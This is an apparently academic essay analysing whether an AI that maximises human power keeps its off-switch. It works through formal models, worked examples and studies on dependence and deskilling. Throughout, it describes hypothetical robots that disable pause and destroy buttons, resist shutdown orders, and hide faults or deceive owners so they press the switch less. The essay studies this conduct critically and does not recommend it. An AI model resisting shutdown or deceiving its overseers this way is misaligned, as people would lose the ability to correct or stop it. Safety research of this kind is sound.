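The proof also assumes that the robot always takes the action with the best score. In practice, Heitzig and Potham want the robot to maximise only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always, because the measure may be wrong. A parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the robot favours better actions, and the robot chooses an action worth $W$ with probability proportional to $(-W)^{-\beta_r}$. In the 2025 experiments, Heitzig and Potham raised $\beta_r$ to 5.

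A soft maximiser only weakly prefers the best policy when the values are close together. In the example with $p=5\%$ and $q=1\%$, the values were −0.995 for enabling only the pause button, −1 for disabling both buttons and −1.048 for enabling both. If the robot made one soft choice among these policies at $\beta_r=5$ and kept to it, it would enable only the pause button 36% of the time, disable both 36% of the time and enable both 28% of the time. The statement that it "will" allow pausing then describes a choice little better than chance. If each button were worth a full bit, with the same person and press probabilities, the robot would enable only the pause button about 80% of the time, both 18% of the time and neither 3% of the time. How reliably a soft maximiser protects the pause button therefore depends on how much value the objective gives the button, even when the best policy is the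 same.

Heitzig and Potham's model of the buttons includes only one human. Their full objective adds up power across people, but their analysis of the buttons doesn't use that part of it. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that earlier work on empowerment-based assistance assumed an AI helping one human in isolation, although homes and hospitals, where several people are often present, are among the most promising places for such help.

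Their formula for several people makes the pause button harder to protect. Suppose one person holds the button and $n$ others depend on the robot to the same degree. The button adds a bit only to its holder's power, while a pause takes $d$ bits from everyone. With $\xi=\eta=1$, the condition becomes

$$\gamma p\,(2^{d}-1)<\frac{1}{2n+1}$$

At $d=2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot with a single owner accepts being off up to 34% of the time. One more person who depends on the robot lowers the limit to 11%, and three more lower it to 4.8%. A person whom the robot obstructs would raise the limit, since a pause would give that person more power.

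The robot in the model is also certain about $x$, $y$ and the objective itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a human who can press a robot's off-switch and a robot that can disable it. It shows that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. It concludes that an appropriate level of uncertainty about the objective makes robots safer.

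In the button model, the robot doesn't learn from a press whether it is helping. Suppose a fault makes the robot a hindrance, but it still believes that its owner has 100 options with it and 90 without. The owner starts pausing it on one step in five. The robot updates only $p$, finds that 20% is above its limit of 9.2%, and disables the pause button. A robot that could doubt its own estimates might instead take the frequent presses as evidence that $x$ is larger than $y$.

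## When people depend on the AI

People can depend on an AI for different reasons, and $d$, the loss from its absence, doesn't distinguish between them. A person may need a household robot to hold them up on the stairs. They may have cooked well but lost the skill after the robot took over the kitchen. Or the measure may count a thousand ways of folding napkins that nobody wants. Any of these could give $d=5$ bits. In each case, with $\gamma=0.99$, no self-term and a switch worth a full bit, the robot would disable a pause button that kept it off more than 20% of the time, even though whether it should resist depends on where the 5 bits come from.

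### Vital functions

Salge and Polani object to kill switches because a sudden stop can cause injuries and because safety sometimes requires a robot to act. A robot pressing on a wound protects the patient only while it keeps pressing. In their laser simulation, the harm would depend on what the switch made the robot do. If the robot froze in front of the beam, the person could still cross, but if it returned to its charger, the beam would block the way again, perhaps with the person halfway across.

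In such cases it can be right to refuse shutdown, but only for a while. Suppose the owner has 8 bits of power with the robot running and 3 bits on a landing with the robot off. If the robot stops halfway up the stairs, the owner has 0 bits until a neighbour arrives 60 time steps later. If it continues for two time steps and stops on the landing, the owner has 190 bits more in total over that period, so a short delay is better. But stopping on the landing still leaves the owner with 5 bits less at every time step than if the robot kept running, so a robot that can ignore the press has a reason to keep ignoring it, even the next day. To justify a refusal, the robot should instead compare stopping now with stopping at the next safe moment. It should then stop at that moment, however useful it would be afterwards.

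Even a short delay relies on the robot's judgement when the owner may doubt it. The owner might be pressing the button because the robot is about to drop them. Designers can take the decision away from the robot by building the delay into the switch, as in a lift that travels to the nearest floor before it stops. They can also add a second switch that cuts the power at once. These switches don't solve the problem for an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators day and night. It can be switched off safely only when staff or another machine can take over, which depends on whether the hospital has kept an alternative ready.

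### Options that nobody asked for

The measure counts options without asking whether the person wants them, so the choice of goals can make a person look dependent. Suppose the owner has $m$ options without the robot, and the robot adds $a$ more that exist only while it is running. If the list of goals divides each added option into $v$ variants, the measured loss is

$$d=\log_2\frac{m+va}{m}$$

Dividing every option in the same way would leave $d$ unchanged. The distortion arises when the list describes the robot's services in finer detail than the rest of the owner's life. Since these services need a running robot, a larger $d$ also lowers the switch value to $\log_2(1+2^{-d})$. With $m=a=8$, $\gamma=0.99$ and no self-term, the effect is large:

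| Variants of each robot service | $d$ | Switch value ($b$) | Highest $p$ (pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 59% |
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 0.13 bits | 3.7% |
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.22% |

An owner who doesn't care how the robot folds the napkins is no more dependent on it in the bottom row than in the top row. But the time the robot tolerates being off falls from about seven months a year to less than a day.

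Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state of the world a separate goal. This would remove the designer's discretion, but it would also credit the AI with every distinguishable state it can produce. An AI that can paint any of a million pictures multiplies the number of states its owner can reach by a million, a gain of nearly 20 bits, even if the owner never looks at a picture.

Human error limits this inflation, but only weakly for a person who chooses carefully. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the number of options that gives the most power rises from six at $\beta_h=2$ to about 22,000 at $\beta_h=10$.

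They also mention that the AI could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. If every variant in the bottom row had a weight of 1%, $d$ would return to 1 bit. But to set the weights, the AI would have to form beliefs about what people want, which the measure was designed to avoid, and the AI could underestimate how much they want it switched off.

### Lost skills

Dependence can also grow because $x$, the person's power without the AI, has fallen. Randomised trials give the best evidence that this happens to individual skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. The second used fraction problems and had 585 participants after exclusions. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 11 problems, while the others worked without AI. The sidebar then disappeared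 without warning, much as if someone had switched the AI off, and everyone tried the same three problems. The group that had used GPT-5 solved 71% of them, compared with 77% in the control group.

The gap was wider in the first experiment, at 57% against 74%, but the comparison was less fair. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and weak solvers in the AI group could reach three with the AI's help. People in the AI group also skipped more of the final problems, 20% against 11%. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was smaller and not statistically significant.

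How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had performed similarly on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that hints protected them.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, though some may have asked because they were already weaker solvers. The first finding is relevant to an AI that maximises human power, because such an AI has a strong incentive to make its help quick and easy to get.

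These experiments lasted minutes. The best-known evidence from working life comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that they looked only at procedures done without the AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it.

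The study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to it. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per procedure didn't fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. For inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Some inexperienced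 doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be consistent. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, $x$ is lowest just after someone switches the AI off and recovers if it stays off for a long time. The experienced Norwegians had also gained no measurable benefit from the AI, so they had little to become dependent on.

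The measured losses are small when converted to bits, the unit of the objective. If a person's chance of reaching each goal alone fell from 77% to 71%, as in the second fraction experiment, goal-based power with $\zeta=2$ would fall by 0.23 bits. To lose 5 bits, the person would have to lose not only skills but also other ways of getting things done, as when local shops close because everyone's robot orders online.

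### Lost institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could lose its alternatives in this way, without any AI seeking power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to citizens or educate them. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue.

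People can lose alternatives to AI even before it arrives. When they expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms and workers stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the switch to AI more likely and more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Attempts to repair one institution can also weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they keep their income but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

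This argument is theoretical. If it is right, a society could have a working off-switch for its AI systems but nobody left who could run the hospitals or the payment system after using it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Heitzig and Potham cite the danger of gradual disempowerment as one reason for an objective based on human power. Their objective would penalize a fall in what people can achieve while the AI is running. It is less sensitive to a fall in $x$ alone, because $x$ enters the calculation only through the times when the AI expects to be off.

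### Whether the objective rewards dependence

In the additive model, an AI with a working pause button is off for a share $\gamma p$ of its discounted future. One bit added to $x$ is therefore worth

$$\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma p}$$

times as much as one bit added to $y$. Lowering $x$ never raises the score in itself, so the AI has no reason to make people helpless for its own sake. But if it expects to be off only 1% of the time, a bit of $x$ is worth about 1% of a bit of $y$. The AI would then accept a 5-bit fall in $x$ in return for a gain of just over 0.05 bits in $y$.

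An experiment by Heitzig and Potham shows help that doesn't create dependence. In all five training runs, a robot in a small grid world learned to fetch a key, unlock a door that blocked the human's way, and step aside. The human can then go through the door whether the robot is on or off.

Suppose the robot could instead keep the door locked and open it on request. If both kinds of help gave the human the same power while the robot was on, the robot would unlock the door permanently if there were any chance of it being paused. But if the doorman robot also carries bags, the human gains 0.1 bits of power while it is on. When it is off, the human has 3 bits less than they would with an unlocked door. The robot would then choose to be a doorman if it predicts that it will be off less than about 3% of the time.

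A destroy button gives $x$ more weight, because destruction is permanent. The ratio is then $\gamma q/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.99 at $q=1\%$ and $\gamma=0.99$, so power without the AI counts almost as much as power with it. But an AI with $d=5$ wouldn't leave a destroy button working at that press probability. For as long as it does leave the button working, the destroy condition keeps the ratio below

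$$\frac{b}{d+re}$$

With $b=1$, $d=5$ and $re=0.3$, this is 19%. The corresponding ceiling for a pause button is 23%. The AI would have a strong reason to preserve people's independence only at press probabilities that also give it a reason to disable the switch.

The curved scoring in Heitzig and Potham's button model helps somewhat. In their option-counting version, with 100 options while the robot is running, 10 while it is off, and $p=0.1\%$, one more option during a pause is worth about 8% as much as one more while the robot is running. If every option counted equally, it would be worth 0.1% as much. But with the same curve, the robot's limit on $p$ is barely higher, at 0.12%.

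### The dependence loop

Suppose an owner keeps the household robot off for 20% of the time. With $b=1$, $re=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the robot's tolerance changes as follows:

| What has happened | $y$ | $x$ | $d$ | Highest $p$ (pause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot helps a little | 6 | 5 | 1 | 78% |
| It takes over most of the housework | 8 | 5 | 3 | 31% |
| The owner forgets how to cook and the local shop closes | 8 | 3 | 5 | 19% |
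| With the button disabled, more alternatives disappear | 8 | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The robot's help first raises $d$ by raising $y$. The owner then practises less and $x$ falls. In the third row, the owner's 20% exceeds the limit and the robot disables the button. It now expects never to be off, so the weight on $x$ drops to zero. From then on, the robot would accept any loss in $x$ for any gain in $y$. For example, it would give away the owner's pans to make room for a second charger. If a technician repaired the button at the last stage, the robot would disable it again if the owner used it at least 14% of the time.

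The robot doesn't have to plan any of this, and its estimate of $d$ can be wrong. Heitzig and Potham write that a robot might disable the pause button if it "considers itself very empowering". That description fits an AI that overestimates its own usefulness as well as one that is indispensable. The robot's work can also increase dependence by accident. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. If the person can use those findings only through the robot, the findings raise $y$ but not $x$.

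The owner may also press the button less often as each press does them more harm. If $p$ falls from 20% to 1%, the robot still leaves the button working in every row of the table. But the weight on $x$ falls from 25% to 1%, so the robot has less reason to preserve the owner's alternatives. The loop can therefore end with the owner depending on the robot too much to use the switch, even though it still works.

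### Teaching, tools and backups

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with their objective to teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition and don't prove it. The intuition is reasonable, because a person who can cook has more power both when the robot is off and when it is busy elsewhere, and some skills raise $y$ directly. An AI that expects to break down also has the same reason to prepare people as one that expects to be paused.

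Teaching usually has a cost, however, because a person who is learning to cook gets supper later. Suppose lessons take ten steps, cost the owner 1 bit at each step, and then raise $x$ by 2 bits for good, so that $d$ falls from 5 to 3. The robot can give the lessons or not, and it can leave its pause button working or disable it permanently. With $b=1$ and no self-term, it teaches in these ranges:

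| Discount factor ($\gamma$) | Pause probabilities at which the robot teaches |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None |
| 0.99 | 5.3% to 29% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% to 33% |

Below the range, the robot is off too rarely for the lessons to be worthwhile. Above it, the robot disables the button, and the lessons then bring no benefit. The part of the range above 20% best supports the optimistic view, because at $\gamma=0.99$ a robot that couldn't teach would disable its button there, while one that can teach does better by reducing the owner's dependence and keeping the extra bit from a working switch. A self-term of $re=0.3$ lowers the top of the range from 29% to 26%.

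A short time horizon makes a destroy button safer, but, as the first row shows, it also removes the AI's reason to help people become more independent. Salge and Polani acknowledge that their robot would need a far longer time horizon to accept a loss of human options now for a benefit later. They compare this trade-off to environmental laws, which restrict what people may do today to prevent future damage.

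The same calculation applies to tools and backups as to lessons. A stairlift that works without the robot raises $x$ at once and takes no practice, so the robot has a reason to install one at a lower press probability if the stairlift burdens the owner less than lessons would. A stairlift can also replace a vital function that teaching can't, since an owner with bad knees can't learn to climb stairs unaided.

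Some evidence suggests that AI can raise $x$. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed over less of their thinking to a language model when they received feedback on how they were using it. It also cites earlier work in which assistants that guided people without giving answers prevented a loss of skill but didn't make people better than those who had no AI.

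An AI that maximises human power might still give the answer rather than a hint. Suppose a hint gets people to each goal three steps later than a direct answer. With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and $\zeta=2$, the delay reduces their power by 0.09 bits while the AI is on. If the gap between the two groups in the fraction experiment were entirely due to how they used the AI, hints would leave people with 0.45 bits more power when it is off. The AI would then give hints only if it expected to be off at least 16% of the time. An owner who switched the robot off one day a week, or 14% of the time, would get the cooking lessons at $\gamma=0.99$ but not the hints.

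## What the AI assumes about the person holding the switch

The owner determines the true press rate, for example by switching the robot off one day a week, but the robot uses its own estimate of that rate to decide whether to keep the switch. It also relies on its own estimate of $d$, the power its owner would lose without it. These estimates are most likely to be inaccurate when something is wrong with the robot, which is when the owner most needs the switch.

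In the button model, a robot with an undetected fault disabled its pause button because its owner pressed it so often. The same fault had left the robot's estimate of $d$ too high and given the owner a reason to press more often.

Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the AI's world model, its level of detail and the choice of possible goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave.

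An overestimate of the press rate is harder to correct than an underestimate. Suppose an owner tries out a new robot by pausing it on three of its first ten steps, but would later pause it only 2% of the time. With $b=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and no self-term, a robot that believes $d=5$ tolerates a press rate of up to 20%. If it estimates the rate at 30%, it disables the button and never observes the lower rate. If its first estimate is too low, it leaves the button enabled, and later presses correct the error. Disabling the button also ends the pauses that would have shown how well the owner copes alone, so an inflated $d$ can last indefinitely. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Orseau and Armstrong's related warning that a learning system may respond to interruptions by learning to disable the red button.

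### A press as evidence

A press tells the robot in Heitzig and Potham's button model no more about its own conduct than a power cut would. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from the opposite assumption. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The robot wants to maximise that value but doesn't know what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to decide. The human's payoffs, which the robot shares, are:

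| Robot's choice | Human presses the off-switch | Human lets the robot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks that rearranging the kitchen has a 75% chance of being worth 4 to its owner and a 25% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, an owner who knows what they want will press the switch only in the bad case, so waiting is worth $0.75\times4=3$. The general advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

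$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\ \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\bigr\}$$

This is 2 in the example, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot accepts the switch because a press is evidence that acting would have been a mistake.

The result does not hold if presses are unrelated to $U$. If the owner pressed the switch at random a quarter of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.75, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by waiting if it models the human's presses as random in this way. Heitzig and Potham's robot models the human this way, so it keeps the switch only because of the switch value $b$.

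Pressing the switch also shows that the owner wants the robot off. But the robot doesn't infer people's goals, so its measure of the owner's power gives the goal "robot off" no more weight after the press than before.

Even a robot that ignores its owner's wishes could learn from presses about its owner's power, however. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a fault. If it does, $d$ is −2 and the owner presses pause on half of all steps. If it doesn't, $d$ is 5 and the owner presses on 5% of steps. Since $p$ and $d$ now vary together, the additive pause condition depends on the average of their product:

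$$b>\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[p\,d]$$

At first this average is 0.125. If the owner presses on two steps in a row, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 92%, and the average falls to −0.9. The presses make the switch more valuable in the robot's calculation, whereas the robot in the button model would raise only $p$.

Thorstad makes a similar argument against Thornley's theorem about agents that try to prevent the off switch from being pressed, adding an earlier stage in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. Such a request is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous, so many agents would then prefer to be off. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has picked up but drops it when told to. But a request can change the decision of an AI that maximises human power only by changing its estimates of that power. If an owner wants the robot off because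 it insults the guests, the request gives the robot no new information about human power.

### Mistaken people and overconfident robots

The argument for waiting weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the kitchen example, an owner who makes the wrong decision with probability $\epsilon$ lowers the value of waiting to $3-5\epsilon$, so the robot should wait only if $\epsilon$ is below 40%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 4, it should wait only if $\epsilon$ is below 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that it would be irresponsible to put a big red off-switch in a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

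They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot continue, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$\pi'(U)$ measures how sharply the human's decision responds to the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds less reason to defer when the robot is too certain of what an irrational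 human wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. According to *The Veto Variable*, Carey found that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about human values or rationality can still resist correction, even within this framework. The switch is also less secure if the robot can learn about $U$ in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

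### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side private information. In one example, an AI writes code to delete files on a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

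| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So the AI bypasses the human when it has legacy code, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

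Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a second example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI writes code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| Computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the AI does best by running code A at once and waiting only with code B, which averages 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. Because the AI waits only with code B, the human can infer the code type and stop the code on version 1.0 but allow it on version 1.1.

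Garber and colleagues show that always waiting is optimal if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. But partial transparency may backfire, because a limited message channel can reduce deference. The analysis covers a single decision with no penalty for asking the human, and it doesn't establish how often such cases arise in practice. A household robot that maximises its owner's power would also know things its owner doesn't, such as which stair is loose, and shared interests alone wouldn't make it wait.

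### Asking for confirmation

Human error also matters after the AI has agreed to follow orders. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time. The robot commits in advance to a number $k$, which counts the original order and the confirmations that must follow it. If all $k$ answers agree, the robot obeys. Otherwise, the process starts again. Each answer takes one step, so the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is

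$$C(k)=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\bigl(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\bigr)}$$

With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Requests for confirmation | Chance that the robot does the wrong thing | $C(k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.891 |
| One | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.14% | 0.958 |
| Three | 0.015% | 0.941 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version gave two requests, but its formula omitted the delay in the successful round. Two requests are best at $\gamma_h=0.999$. The number can also fall when people make many mistakes, because a careless person often fails to confirm a correct order. A robot that maximised channel capacity wouldn't ask at all, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

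A single confirmation is a sensible safeguard on a destroy button, but these figures assume a robot that values only the human's present power ($\gamma=0$). A robot that also values later power asks more often, as Heitzig and Potham note in the 2025 version, because delay preserves that power. In the additive model, each step that postpones destruction is worth $d+b$, or 6 bits at $d=5$ and $b=1$. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the robot expects a destroy order on 1% of steps, which is rare enough that it keeps the button. The delay from a second request gains about 0.05 bits per step on average, while the slower response loses the owner at most 0.02 bits. The robot therefore asks again, although one request was best for carrying out the owner's wishes. The objective rewards the delay equally whether the order is deliberate or a mistake.

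Only the commitment to a fixed $k$ stops the robot from asking again forever. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey because the human otherwise couldn't attain the goal. But that affects the robot's plans before the order, when a reliable switch still adds to the human's power. Once the owner has ordered the robot's destruction, an uncommitted robot gains 6 bits by asking once more, and it faces the same choice at the next step.

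### Binding promises

Heitzig and Potham show why an AI that maximises human power would often make promises. In an example from the 2025 version, a robot can do task A or task B, and its owner has two buttons. If the robot commits to what each button does, a rational owner can get either task for certain and has 1 bit of power. If the robot simply does task A, the owner has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't explain them, the owner has to guess and has only a 50% chance of getting whichever task they want. With $\zeta=2$, that is −1 bit, so by this measure a helpful plan the owner doesn't know about is worse than no choice.

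Their general proof, however, covers a perfectly rational human and a robot that always takes the best action. In that case, the robot commits only to the policy it would follow anyway. If that policy is to ignore destroy orders, the robot commits to ignoring them, and its owner then knows that the button does nothing.

The proof assumes that the robot will later follow the policy that was best at the outset, but with an off-switch it may not. Suppose a destroy button only sends a request, with $b=1$, $d=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a 2% chance of a request per step. In the additive model, a binding promise to obey raises the objective by 5.4 bits in total, because it gives the owner a working switch until they use it. But when the request arrives, obeying lowers the objective by 18 bits, so a robot that hadn't bound itself would refuse.

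But it favours the promise only when the destroy condition holds. When the chance of a request is 10% per step, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so the robot makes no promise. A commitment can stop the robot from changing its mind after a press, but it can't protect the switch if the robot already expected a net loss from it. The robot would also need some way to bind itself, such as handing control of its power supply to someone else.

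### Influencing how often people press

An AI that leaves its pause button working still gains if people press it less. Each step is worth $b-\gamma p(d+re)$ more with a working button than with a disabled one. With $d=5$, $re=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, reducing $p$, the share of time spent paused, from 10% to 2% adds 0.42 bits per step. The AI would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.42 bits of its owner's power to achieve this.

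The robot might fix the faults that made people press the switch, or it might hide them. Both lower $p$. A real repair also raises $y$, but hiding a fault may be quicker. Goal-based power discourages some lies. If the robot said that the switch was broken, an owner who wanted the robot off wouldn't try it, so the switch would stop adding to their measured power. The measure doesn't discourage lies about whether there is any reason to press the switch. Those lies lower $p$ but leave $b$ unchanged, as when a robot persuades its owner that it is indispensable.

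Heitzig and Potham give an example in which their objective rewards false beliefs. Two people can each cooperate or act selfishly, and each does best to cooperate if the other is selfish. If both have correct beliefs, one exploits the other, and their chances of success are 100% and 33%. If the robot convinces each that the other will be selfish, both cooperate and each succeeds 75% of the time, which the objective scores higher. This deception is about other people, but nothing in the objective rules out deception about the switch. Garber and colleagues similarly find that an AI can have an incentive to give a person less information if that person doesn't take the AI's behaviour into account.

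*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, includes this kind of influence in its definition of the shutdown problem. The AI first makes a decision that can affect the human's instruction, then decides whether to obey. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes three conditions from that paper: the AI shuts down when told to, the human tells it to shut down whenever that would be better, and immediate shutdown does no harm on average. Deception undermines the second condition even if the AI always obeys, and heavy dependence on the AI undermines the third.

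When $d+re$ is negative, an AI can also gain from extra presses, like the faulty robot that would press its own destroy button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shares Thornley's requirement that an AI neither block nor force its own shutdown. An AI that maximises human power meets that requirement only if it has no effective way to change $p$, or if $d+re$ is close to zero.

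### One switch and several people

When several people live with the robot, it must also estimate how much power each of them has. Heitzig and Potham combine the powers $I_h$ of all the people into

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

People with little power dominate this sum. With $\xi=1$, someone with 0 bits contributes 1 to it, while someone with 5 bits contributes only 1/32. By a corollary, if $k\le2^{\xi}-1$, no gain to $k$ people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking another person from 1 bit to 0. At $\xi=1$, this protects a person's last two-way choice against any such gain to one other person, but two others can outweigh it if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. The protection holds against three others at $\xi=2$ and seven at $\xi=3$.

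Whether this helps the person with the switch depends on who they are. Suppose Anna has 5 bits with or without the robot. Ben can't leave his bed unaided and has 1 bit while the robot runs and 0 bits while it is off. A working pause button adds 1 bit to the power of whoever holds it. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=1$, the robot tolerates being off for these shares of the time:

| Holder of the button | $\xi=1$ | $\xi=2$ |
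|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Ben | No limit | No limit |

If Ben holds the button, it gives him a choice he badly needs, so the robot leaves it working however often he uses it. If Anna holds it, her extra bit hardly affects the sum, while every pause takes away Ben's last choice. In both cases the robot gives priority to Ben's power because he has the least. This would protect a patient from a careless visitor. But a robot that overestimated Ben's dependence could also take the switch away from Anna, even if she was pressing it because the robot was hurting him.

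The formula depends only on how much power people have, so it gives no special standing to an owner, a doctor or a safety inspector. Suppose an inspector can pause a system with 1,000 users. Everyone has 10 bits of power while it runs, the button gives the inspector one more, and each user loses 1 bit during a pause. With $\xi=\eta=1$, the system would disable the button if it expected to be off for more than 0.05% of the time, or about four hours a year, even though no user loses more than half of their options during a pause.

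Giving the users a vote on shutdown might not help, because one vote among a thousand rarely decides the result and so adds little to each user's power. Heitzig and Potham mention that the objective could instead measure the collective power of groups, so that a switch the users can operate only together would count toward their power.

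## Changes to the objective that would protect the switch

An AI that maximises both terms leaves a destroy button working if $b(1-\gamma)>\gamma q(d+re)$. Designers can try to change this condition by removing the AI's interest in itself, reducing people's dependence on it, or making the switch worth more. They can also stop the decision about the switch from depending on this comparison.

### Removing the self-term

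Setting $w_r$ to zero removes $re$, so the AI no longer has a reason to prefer itself to an equally good replacement. But $d$ remains, so the highest $q$ hardly changes when people depend heavily on the AI. Heitzig and Potham's robot has no self-term and still usually disables its destroy button. They also expect that the robot might increase its own power more than people's, because their objective ignores the AI's power and doesn't limit it.

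A designer could go further and make the self-weight negative. With $e=3$ and $d=5$, an $r$ of −1.67 brings $d+re$ to zero, so the AI loses nothing from a press. But $d$ changes over time, and if it rises to 7, the AI again has a reason to resist. If it falls to 3, the AI gains from being switched off. A negative weight also rewards the AI for weakening itself in ways unrelated to the switch, such as breaking its own gripper.

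### Planning for failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it had a probability $\delta$ of failing at each step, either temporarily or permanently. This is meant to discourage the AI from making people too dependent on it. They set $\delta$ above $1-\gamma$, and the additive model suggests why. If failure is permanent, $x$, the person's power without the AI, gets the same weight relative to $y$ as it would from a destroy button pressed with probability $\delta$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=1\%$, the AI gives $x$ and $y$ almost equal weight. The AI could disable such a button, but it could not disable an assumption that its designers built into its world model.

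An AI that expects never to be off doesn't give the cooking lessons described earlier. With this hedge, the same AI expects the lessons to take away about 9 bits in total and add about 81, so it teaches. The highest $q$ for the destroy button rises from 0.20% to 0.41% because the AI's horizon is shorter, and then to 0.68% once the lessons have cut $d$ from 5 to 3.

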